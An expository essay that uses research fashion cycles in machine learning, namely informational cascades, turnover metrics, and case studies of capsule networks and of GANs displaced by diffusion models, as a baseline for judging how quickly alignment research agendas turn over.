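# Fashion cycles in machine learning as a baseline for turnover in alignment research

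## What a research fashion is and how turnover is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers select the papers. They usually also post their work on arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review. Alignment research is a much smaller field that aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to notice when they don't. Some of this research appears at the same conferences and on arXiv, but much of it appears only on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or on the blogs of AI laboratories, so a count of conference papers leaves it out.

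A *fashion cycle* is a rise and fall in the attention a topic gets. A machine learning technique can attract hundreds of papers within a few years and then lose most of its following, and some alignment research programmes have also become mostly inactive. The term applies whether researchers followed the evidence or one another. *Turnover* is the rate at which researchers in a field drop topics and replace them. Judging whether turnover in alignment research is unusually fast requires figures from another field for comparison, and machine learning is the obvious choice because it is a neighbouring field.

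### Does fashion in science exist?

In 1969 the sociologist Diana Crane published a paper titled "Fashion in Science: Does It Exist?" The question is hard to answer because everyone expects science to change, and researchers may crowd into a new topic simply because it is fruitful. To call this a fashion in the unflattering sense, one has to show that the crowd itself drew people in, beyond the merits of the work.

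Publication records rarely show whether researchers entered an area to imitate others or to test and extend earlier ideas. In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969) analysed twenty-five years of publications in one research area of sociology. About a third of the area's innovations appeared when only 5 percent of its authors had published in it. The many authors who came later could have been doing either.

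In *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, written in the 1960s, Barber complained that scientists used the word "fashion" as a label in place of an explanation. In one of his examples, a scientist asked to explain why colleagues had ignored some biochemical work from 1942 for years and then suddenly taken it up answered, "Guess it's just science following fashion." Barber also noticed that people use the word when they dislike the field that is growing. He proposed looking instead at seven sources of change: new ideas, new methods, new access to data, new recruits, new funds, new posts, and the social problems of the day.

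German physiology in the nineteenth century is his best case. German universities gave 26 scientists their first chair in physiology between 1855 and 1874, but only nine in the next twenty years, because the incumbents stayed for decades. Historians counted 321 German discoveries relevant to physiology during the expansion and 232 in the twenty years after it. Ambitious young scientists turned to hygiene and psychiatry, where universities were still creating chairs. This rise and fall happened without anyone refuting physiology, and the figures give no evidence that scientists were imitating one another.

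### Informational cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the best-known model of how sensible people could produce a fashion. An *informational cascade* occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to copy them regardless of his or her own information. The people in the model do not enjoy conforming for its own sake.

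To apply this general model to research, suppose a new method is equally likely to be worth a year's work or worthless. Researchers decide one after another whether to take it up. Each runs a private pilot experiment that correctly indicates which it is 75 percent of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their pilot results.

1. Researcher 1 has nothing but her pilot, and follows it. Say it looks good and she adopts the method.
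2. Researcher 2 can infer from her choice that her pilot looked good. If his does too, he adopts. If his looks bad, the two results cancel, the odds are even again, and he tosses a coin. Say he adopts.
3. Researcher 3 sees two adoptions, and her own pilot looks bad. For a good method, two adoptions followed by a bad pilot have a probability of 0.656 × 0.25 = 0.164. For a worthless one, the figure is 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117. The chance that the method is good is therefore 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.117), or 58 percent, and she adopts against her own evidence.

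Researcher 3 would have adopted no matter what her pilot showed, so her choice gives researcher 4 no new information. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. The cascade has started, and it is based on at most two pilots.

How often does the crowd end up right? If *p* is the accuracy of a pilot, the probability of a correct cascade in a long queue is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

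which for *p* = 0.75 comes to 0.81. A single researcher working alone would be right 75 percent of the time, so the whole procession hardly improves on one person. If just eleven researchers pooled their pilot results and went with the majority, they would be right about 97 percent of the time. In the other 19 percent of cases the entire field takes up a worthless method or passes over a good one.

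Cascades are also fragile, unlike other kinds of conformity, which strengthen as more people join. Imitators add no evidence to the two pilots that started the cascade, so a little public information can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that an average of one public result per thousand people, each no more accurate than a private pilot, raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 0.81 to 0.86. Ten per thousand raise it to 0.98. If research works anything like this, an open and careful comparison of methods is far more useful than another adopter.

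A rise and collapse in the number of papers on a topic doesn't show that a cascade broke. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 growers in a New Mexico village who came across a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None of them planted it in 1945, 60 percent did in 1947, and only 3 percent did two years later, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The economists suggest that this may be a mistaken cascade that corrected itself. But the same percentages would appear if every grower had judged the corn for himself, first on yield and later on taste. The two explanations differ in what each grower privately believed when he planted. Adoption figures don't record that, just as counts of papers don't record what researchers privately believed when they chose a topic.

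Bikhchandani and colleagues also attribute conformity to penalties for deviants, a taste for conforming, communication, and payoffs that grow with the number of users. The last of these is common in research, since a popular method comes with shared code and reviewers who understand it. In a cascade, they expect people to act in sequence, to observe others' actions more than their reasons, and sometimes to ignore their own private information. Research fits this description only partly, because a published paper reveals evidence as well as a choice of method, and in the model a long enough run of visible contrary evidence changes what the crowd does. A cascade is more plausible where failed experiments go unpublished, because researchers then see who adopted a method but not who tried it without success.

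### Four ways a topic ends

Attention to a topic can fall for several reasons. Evidence may have shown that its central claim was false. The method may have worked, but another did the job better or with fewer resources. *Absorption*, in which the topic becomes part of another, is harder to see because people keep using the idea while its label disappears from titles and keywords. Researchers may also leave a topic without settling whether its ideas were right or useful.

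Political science has a good example of researchers leaving a dispute without settling it. *Intellectual Fads in Political Science* (Peng, 1994) traced two subfields through decades of publications. One was the study of who holds power in American towns. Floyd Hunter had asked prominent citizens to name the powerful and found an economic elite. Robert Dahl had followed actual decisions and found power spread among shifting coalitions. Their followers kept confirming one school or questioning the other, until by 1976 an observer could call the specialty passé, although neither side had won. Peng wrote that the two subfields left "promises unfulfilled and problems unsolved".

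All of these endings can produce the same falling curve. Telling them apart requires reading the papers to find out what the last ones reported and whether the ideas continue under other names. L. S. Penrose, whom Peng takes as a model, did some of this in an early study of a medical craze, the use of thallium to treat skin disease. He followed the literature over 26 years and separated the articles that described treated cases from the critical ones. Even that simple sorting gives a better idea of why enthusiasm faded than a total count of articles would.

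### Methods and problems

A *method* is a way of doing something. Generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training one network to fool another, are a method, and so are sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into pieces that a person may be able to interpret. A *problem* is something that needs solving. Robustness is the problem of keeping a system working when someone tampers with its inputs, and oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to check.

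The distinction between methods and problems matters because they turn over for different reasons. A method can be replaced by a better one, but a problem goes away only when people solve it, decide it was never a real problem, or stop working on it. Quick turnover of methods for a lasting problem may simply be progress, while quick turnover of problems would be much more unusual. Alignment researchers also often organise their work into larger units called *research agendas*. Each combines a stated problem with a programme of work on it that identifiable people pursue over several years. Comparing machine learning's methods with alignment's agendas would show a difference in turnover even if researchers in the two fields behaved identically.

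Keyword counts can make relabelling look like turnover. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. They found that authors at ACL, the main conference on language processing, tend to label papers by task, while authors at ICML tend to label them by method. At ACL, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban describe the older tasks as displaced. But translation is a task and a language model is a method that can be used for it, so some of the apparent displacement may be relabelling.

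### Share, count, half-life and survival

A topic's *count* is the number of papers on it in a year. Its *share* is the count divided by the number of all papers in the field that year:

share = count / all papers

Suppose 10 of a field's 100 papers deal with some topic, and some years later 12 of 1,000 do. The number of papers on the topic has risen by 20 percent, but their share of the field has fallen by 88 percent, from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. Reporting only one of these changes can make the topic look either growing or nearly abandoned.

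The example resembles real conference growth. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant number of papers would also have lost about 88 percent of its share.

A topic's measured size depends on which keywords are counted. In 2025, about 1,296 papers at those conferences had the label "large language models", while 3,720 had some keyword containing "language model". A paper can also belong to several topics. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) handles this by splitting each abstract into proportions, such as 60 percent one topic and 40 percent another, and then averaging them over a conference. Small samples can also produce misleading shifts, which matters for any small field. In that study, one conference appeared to move sharply towards new topics in a year for which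 the data included only one paper.

The *half-life* of a topic is the time it takes to fall from its peak share of papers to half that share. If a topic peaks at 8 percent of papers in 2016 and then falls to 7, 5 and 4 percent in the next three years, its half-life is three years. Unlike in radioactive decay, the share won't necessarily halve again in the next three years. Half-lives also get shorter when the total number of papers grows. The five conferences grew by about 30 percent a year, and at that rate a topic with the same number of papers each year loses half its share in under three years. An average half-life exaggerates how fast topics fade if it leaves out those that haven't halved yet, because among topics that peaked recently, only the fast-fading ones have had time to halve.

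For whole fields the useful measure is the *survival rate*, S: the fraction of topics on an earlier list that are still active on a later one. Lists come at different intervals, so S needs converting to a yearly figure. If researchers drop the same fraction *d* of the remaining topics every year, then after *n* years (1 − d)ⁿ of them are left, and solving for *d* gives

yearly drop rate = 1 − S^(1/n)

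If 12 of 20 topics in a hypothetical field are still active five years later, the survival rate S is 0.6 and the yearly drop rate is 1 − 0.6^(1/5), or 9.7 percent. If 4 of 10 topics in a second field are still active after ten years, S is only 0.4, but the yearly drop rate is 8.8 percent, slightly lower than in the first field.

These numbers are imprecise because the lists are small. Counting one more of the 20 topics as active lowers the drop rate to 8.3 percent, and counting one fewer raises it to 11.3 percent. The threshold for calling a topic active is also partly arbitrary. Peng found small rebounds in one of his subfields in 1989 and 1991, but they disappeared when he excluded authors who had published on the subject only once. A topic that goes quiet and then revives may count as dropped or active, depending on the year of the second list.

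### Reference classes

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that people use to judge what is normal for a new one. If 60 percent of comparable topics lasted five years, then 60 percent is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a new topic will last that long, when nothing else is known about it. Further information should change the guess, though often not by much. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a set of warning signs for topics about to surge. Of the topics those signs picked out, 27 percent went on to surge, which is twice the base rate of 13.5 percent but still means that almost three in four picks were wrong.

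A survival rate for research topics has to come from a list that someone drew up before the outcomes were known. Peng chose his two subfields partly because both had risen and then declined, so they can help explain how decline happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does. The same is true of the few famous machine learning techniques that people remember because the excitement about them ended.

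A new case also may not belong in the reference class. An alignment agenda with five people working on it may resemble a small branch of mathematics more than an image-generation technique with thousands of users. And a normal rate of turnover does not show whether researchers were right to leave. The shortage of professorships explains quite well why young Germans gave up on physiology, but it is not evidence that physiology had run out of things to discover.

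## Capsule networks: an architecture that did not scale

In the 2010s the standard tool for recognising objects in pictures was the convolutional neural network, which applies small learned feature detectors at every position in an image. Many of these networks also use *max-pooling*, which keeps only a detector's strongest response in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact location. Pooling makes a network tolerant of small shifts, but it loses information about how parts fit together. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only in the right arrangement, and a network that keeps only their rough positions may classify a jumbled set as a face.

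Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed an alternative called *capsules* with two colleagues in 2011, but that system still had to be given part of the geometry. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented the first complete version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). They objected to pooling and to the way convolutional networks handle new viewpoints. Convolution copes well with sideways movement, but for rotation or stretching, a designer has to add detectors or training images, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary.

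### How dynamic routing works

A capsule is a small group of neurons whose output is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that a particular object or part is in the image. Its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. Capsules in lower layers represent parts and those in higher layers represent wholes, so for each image the network must assign each part to a whole. For a handwritten digit, the result should be a *parse tree*, like a diagram of a sentence, with pen strokes at the bottom and the digit at the top.

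*Dynamic routing* assigns parts to wholes. Lower capsule *i* outputs uᵢ, and higher capsule *j* outputs vⱼ.

1. **Prediction vectors.** The network multiplies each part's output by a matrix it has learned for that pair of capsules: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ. The matrix encodes how the part sits within the whole, so a nose at a certain place and angle yields a prediction of where the face should be and how it should tilt.
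2. **Coupling coefficients.** Each part divides its output among the possible wholes in proportions that add up to 1: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The scores b normally start at zero, which makes the first division equal.
3. **Squashing.** Each higher capsule adds up the weighted predictions, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, and rescales the total: vⱼ = [‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)] × sⱼ/‖sⱼ‖. The direction stays the same, while short vectors shrink almost to zero and long ones to just under 1.
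4. **Agreement update.** The network compares each prediction with the higher capsule's actual output by taking their scalar product, which is large when they point the same way, and adds it to the score: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ. It then goes back to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes. Training sets the matrices W for all images, but the network recomputes the coupling coefficients for each one.

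Suppose there are two part capsules and two candidate wholes, A and B. Both parts predict the vector (1, 0) for A. For B, one predicts (0, 1) and the other (0, −1), so their predictions disagree and sum to zero.

| Pass | Each part's coupling to A | Each part's coupling to B | Length of A's output | Length of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
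| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

The network selects A because the parts' predictions for it agree. A was already the strongest candidate after the first pass, when every weight was equal, so a plain average of the predictions would have picked it too. The later passes only increased the network's confidence. This example is artificially easy, but researchers later found that real capsule networks often needed routing about as little.

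### Good results on digits, poor ones on photographs

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The capsule network misclassified 0.25 percent of the test images, and the convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues used for comparison misclassified 0.39 percent. The difference is about 14 images, although the capsule network had 8.2 million parameters and the convolutional network had 35.4 million. Sabour and colleagues also trained the capsule network to redraw the digit from the output of the correct capsule. Routing by itself contributed little, since without this second task the error was 0.35 percent with three passes of routing and 0.34 percent with one.

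Results were more promising on two harder tests, which measured the abilities that capsules were supposed to provide. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 5.2 percent, against 8.1 percent for a convolutional network with twice as many parameters. After training on upright digits, it correctly classified 79 percent of rotated, stretched and slanted ones, compared with 66 percent for a convolutional network.

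The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were a warning that capsule networks might not scale. Seven capsule networks working together had an error of 10.6 percent, about what ordinary convolutional networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on it years before. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds. A capsule network does better when it can account for everything in an image, which is easy with a digit on a black background and hard with a photograph. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, a better approach in principle that needed "a lot more small insights" to overtake a mature technology.

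Many researchers looked for those insights. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) cite 21 later works on capsules (four from 2018, seven from 2019, three from 2020 and seven from 2021). Fifteen of them appeared at leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, CVPR or AAAI). A selective bibliography can't measure the size of a topic, but it shows that the main conferences were still accepting capsule papers four years after the original one. Many of these papers replaced the routing procedure. *DeepCaps* (2019), for example, routed capsules in blocks because stacking the original fully connected layers would have required too many parameters.

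### The hardware lottery

Capsules were also awkward to run. Nearly all machine learning research uses *accelerators*, chips such as GPUs that do many simple calculations at once, and programmers rely on a small set of hand-tuned routines called *kernels* to use them efficiently. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) drew on their own work with capsules to argue that this reliance on a few kernels sped up established models but made new ideas harder to explore.

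Convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but no existing kernel fitted them on accelerators. Compilers that write new kernels automatically could handle only small pieces of code. Barham and Isard tried such tools on a conventional convolution, and after an hour's search one result was still eight times slower than it should have been. The best solution for capsules was to build them from operations that the standard software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang (2018), recovered some of the lost speed in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* by generating custom kernels for parts of the original network, which made training 2.2 times faster.

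*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) used capsules as a current example of a much older pattern, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker calls this winning the *hardware lottery*. Her main historical case is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, and deep networks caught on only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

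Hooker expects such lotteries to become more common. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods with proven commercial uses. An unusual architecture then has to run on hardware designed for other methods, and its poor performance there gives manufacturers no reason to support it. She doesn't claim that capsules would have won on other hardware, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different machines. Like Peng, she picked her cases knowing how they had ended, so they show that unsuitable hardware can make a good idea look bad, but not how often this happens.

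### Tests against better convolutional networks

Hardware matters much less for tiny pictures of digits, which were the basis of capsule networks' reputation. Less than four years after the founding paper, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, returned to the original tests with stronger comparison networks. They suspected that the 2017 comparison network was weak. It ended in two large layers connected to every position in the image, whereas most image classifiers average each detector's responses over the whole image before classifying it.

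A simple conventional network with the same two convolutional layers as the capsule network classified 94.1 percent of the distorted digits correctly, while the capsule network scored 79 percent with more than twice as many parameters. When researchers replaced routing with a plain average of the predictions, the capsule network's score rose to almost 82 percent. This averaging is a form of pooling that discards even more information about position than max-pooling does.

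The complaint about pooling had some merit. On overlapping digits, Gu and colleagues found that the averaging network did much worse than capsules because it reduced both digits to one number per detector. Routing also raised the capsule network's accuracy on this task, from 90.1 to 93.3 percent in one set of trials. But in the main comparison, a conventional convolutional network without pooling, given larger feature detectors, scored 97.1 percent to the capsule network's 95.2. No single convolutional network won every test, so a defender of capsules could still say that one design had done fairly well on all of them, though this is a much more modest claim than the one that had made capsules exciting.

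### Dead capsules

Gu and colleagues tested the original network, which routes between only two layers. Capsules were supposed to build trees with several levels. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for these trees in 121 architectures with up to eight routing layers.

They reasoned that if a network builds a different tree for each image, a capsule should send its output to different parents for different images. In a typical five-layer network trained on digits, capsules in the second and third layers each switched among fewer than two parents on average, so the route was almost the same for every image. Capsules were also supposed to change direction but keep their length when an object turned or stretched, since the object was still there, but their lengths changed more as the distortion grew.

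In the fourth layer of those networks, 63 percent of the capsules were also *dead*, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for every image. This happened because the size of each training adjustment to a matrix W depends on the capsule's output, and the training signal that reaches the capsule depends on the size of the matrix. If the output and the matrix both get close to zero, neither can recover. This can happen in the intermediate layers but not in the top one, because training compares the top layer's output directly with the right answer. Adding layers therefore reduced accuracy. The best network with two routing layers classified 79 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the best with six only 43 percent.

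On distorted digits, Mitterreiter and colleagues got better results with equal, fixed weights than with routing in all the leading models, for example 92 percent instead of 88. They write that the same was true of CIFAR-10, but their own figures contradict this. In the models they list, routing did as well as equal weights or better, and some of the deeper networks collapsed without it. So routing sometimes helped, but it never produced the tree it was supposed to build.

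The original design also needed far too many parameters for large images. With the smallest capsules that Mitterreiter and colleagues considered, its routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST images, and would need about 44 billion for the larger pictures and thousand categories of ImageNet, the main test of image recognition at the time. Later designs avoided much of this growth. The best reached 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against about 90 percent for the leading convolutional networks and transformers, which were two or three years newer. Transformers use *self-attention*, which also combines vectors with weights computed for each input, but takes less time. For *n* vectors of *d* numbers each, self-attention takes time proportional to n²d + nd², and routing takes time proportional to n²d². With 100 vectors of 16 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, routing takes about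 14 times as long.

### A wrong idea or an unfair test?

Hardware best explains the lack of large experiments. If each trial is slow and wastes memory, researchers run fewer of them and may give up before finding the improvements a new method needs. Ordinary deep networks also had vanishing training signals for years before researchers learned to prevent them. With better tools, someone might have found a similar fix for dead capsules.

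But hardware limits don't explain why capsules lost to a simple network on small images of digits, an experiment anyone could run. A better chip wouldn't fix dead capsules either, because the mathematics of training causes them. The tools were only partly responsible for capsules' high computing demands. Better software could remove the hundredfold copying that Barham and Isard described, but the 44 billion parameters were part of the design.

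The evidence against the 2017 architecture is therefore strong, and most of it doesn't depend on hardware. But researchers gave up the architecture without settling whether a network could learn to divide a scene into parts and wholes, and that broader question is still open. Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded only that the original network implemented this idea inadequately. They also noted that capsules have no formal definition, which makes the general idea almost impossible to refute. Hinton proposed a design without routing in 2021, but Mitterreiter and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had built it.

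Recent work still uses capsules, but mostly for specialised problems. *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks* (2025) uses them to screen molecules, and *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) uses them to combine different kinds of information about borrowers. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them because they do well on small datasets, where failure to scale hardly matters. Some theoretical work also continues, with *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) offering a proof that the routing procedure converges.

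Some of these newer papers repeat the original case for capsules without mentioning the challenges to it. *Investigation on deep learning-based galaxy image translation models* (2025), which tries a capsule network on images of spiral and elliptical galaxies, describes the architecture as robust to rotation and viewpoint changes. Engineers have also begun to adapt hardware to capsules. *FastCaps* (2025) and *CapsBeam* (2025) run them on reconfigurable chips, the latter for ultrasound imaging. Both prune the networks so that they fit on the chips.

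## Generative adversarial networks: many variants, then displacement by diffusion models

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) led the field of generative modelling for years before another method replaced them, whereas capsule networks never overtook the standard method of recognising objects. In generative modelling, a program learns from examples to produce new ones, such as realistic photographs of people who do not exist.

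### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other, which they compared to counterfeiters and the police. The *generator* G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The *discriminator* D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity, and the generator to lower it:

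min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E denotes the average over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real images probabilities near 1, and the second is highest when it gives generated images probabilities near 0.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_g(x)]

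where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are how common an image is among real and generated images. If an image is three times as common among the real ones, D* is 0.75. Once the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D* is ½ for every image and V equals −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator can't do better than this, and that training gets there if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator can adjust p_g directly. Real training meets neither condition. In their experiments, the discriminator got one small adjustment for each adjustment of the generator.

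The first results were modest. GANs scored 225 on an estimate of how well each model fitted a set of handwritten digits, against 214 for the best earlier method in the comparison, but they came second on faces. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't claim that their images were better than those of existing methods.

### Why training fails

One difficulty is the *vanishing gradient*. Early in training, the generated images are poor, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Suppose it gives one of them a probability of 0.01 of being real. It computes this probability from an internal score s, using D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The generator is trained to minimise log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to s is −D, so the training signal has a size of only 0.01 when the images most need to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, a version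 called the *non-saturating GAN*. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.99, which is 99 times as strong.

*Mode collapse* is harder to fix. A generator trained on images of all ten digits may produce only convincing sevens, because the formula scores each image separately and doesn't measure variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a single boundary separates the real images from the generated ones, training can reduce the generator's loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, without spreading them over the whole range of real images.

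Training can also cycle without converging, because each network's target moves whenever the other network changes. Even after the generator matches the distribution of real images, it can be pushed away again if the discriminator's output still slopes near those images.

### The wave of variants

Researchers published hundreds of modified GANs and named most of them. A survey, *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018), sorted them by whether they smoothed training, changed the structure, used a particular type of network or served a particular task. *The GAN Zoo*, a public list of named GANs, began as a fun way to keep up with the new papers appearing every week, and dates to April 2017 according to Star History's *hindupuravinash/the-gan-zoo*, a record of the list's popularity. An undated copy that includes papers from 2018 has 280 entries for the letters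 A to L alone. Four are spellings of "ACGAN", and two combine GANs with capsule networks. In *really-awesome-gan*, a similar list with about 3,000 visitors a month, Caesar announced that from November 2017 he would add no more papers because GANs had become mainstream.

Many of these 280 names belong to applications rather than rival algorithms, such as ARIGAN for pictures of plants, BubGAN for bubbles in liquids and CaloGAN for showers of subatomic particles. But many papers proposed a better way to train any GAN, usually with a new *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), for instance, lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability, and limits how sharply that number can change between similar images. WGAN-GP replaces the hard limit with a penalty.

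### Are GANs created equal?

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared the two losses from 2014 with five newer ones. They took unusual care to treat them all alike:

1. All the variants used the same network architecture, except BEGAN, whose design required a different discriminator of about the same size.
2. For each variant and each set of images, they tried 100 random combinations of *hyperparameters*, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment.
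3. They retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting points, and reported the average and the spread, leaving out outliers.

The whole exercise takes almost seven years of computing on a single GPU.

They scored the images by *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which became the standard measure. A network already trained to classify photographs converts each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features for real images (x) and generated ones (g):

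FID = ‖μₓ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σ_g − 2(ΣₓΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a collapsed generator has a mean of 5 but a standard deviation of 0.5, the generator's FID is 2.25 even though its mean is correct. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety, but it can't detect copying, so a program that stored the training images and returned them would get an excellent score.

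Lucic and colleagues obtained these scores, with the spread between runs:

| Variant | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Celebrity faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
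| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

No variant was best on every dataset. WGAN GP was the best on faces and the worst on digits. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper.

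Their own figures are slightly more favorable to the newer variants than that. WGAN had a lower, and so better, average than the non-saturating GAN on all four sets of images. The difference is negligible for digits and small for CIFAR-10, but well outside the spread between runs for clothing and faces. However, when Lucic and colleagues chose ranges of settings on the clothing images and reused them on the other sets, the non-saturating GAN still performed well, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change. Some differences therefore remained after equal tuning, but they didn't establish a general ranking.

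The amount of tuning often mattered more than the choice of variant. A "bad" GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Researchers who tune a new method thoroughly but take the older method's settings from an old paper are therefore likely to find an improvement, even if the new idea contributes nothing. Reporting only the best of many runs has a similar effect.

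Lucic and colleagues used small images and one architecture, and they acknowledged that larger networks might separate the variants more clearly. Fair comparison remained a problem for years. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), Kurach, Lucic and colleagues attributed the large number of losses and architectures partly to the lack of any measure of how GANs fail. *StudioGAN* (2022), which presented a software library that can reproduce 30 existing GANs, listed practices that still made evaluations unfair.

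GANs as a whole did improve greatly. The best CIFAR-10 score in the 2017 tests was about 55, while Huang and colleagues list 2.42 for a version of StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of 2020. The later model was also given the category of each image, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is far larger than any between the leading losses in the table. The StyleGAN models still used the non-saturating loss from 2014, with a penalty added for stability. The competition between losses produced little measurable progress, and most of the improvement seems to have come from better networks and training techniques.

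### How diffusion models overtook GANs

A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a real photograph, and a network learns to predict the added noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times until a picture remains. The network has no opponent, so its target stays fixed throughout training. Generating an image is slower than with a GAN, which needs only one pass through its network.

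In 2020 diffusion models still lagged behind GANs on difficult images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that GANs led because researchers had spent years refining their architectures and because GANs could sacrifice variety for realism. Dhariwal and Nichol improved the diffusion network, partly with components from BigGAN, the leading GAN on ImageNet. They then added *classifier guidance*, in which a separate network that recognises objects in noisy images pushes each denoising step towards the desired category. A stronger push produces more typical and less varied pictures.

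They also measured realism and variety separately. *Precision* is the fraction of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and *recall* is the fraction of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. These are their results on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

| Model | Steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
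| Diffusion without guidance | 250 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 250 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 25 | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The diffusion models had the best FID on every image dataset that Dhariwal and Nichol tested, but their advantage over BigGAN was mainly in variety. BigGAN had higher precision, and Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' images to be of similar visual quality. The diffusion model's samples included single flamingos and a tench (a freshwater fish) with nobody holding it, which were missing from BigGAN's samples. Without guidance, the diffusion model had a worse FID than BigGAN at the image size used for these samples.

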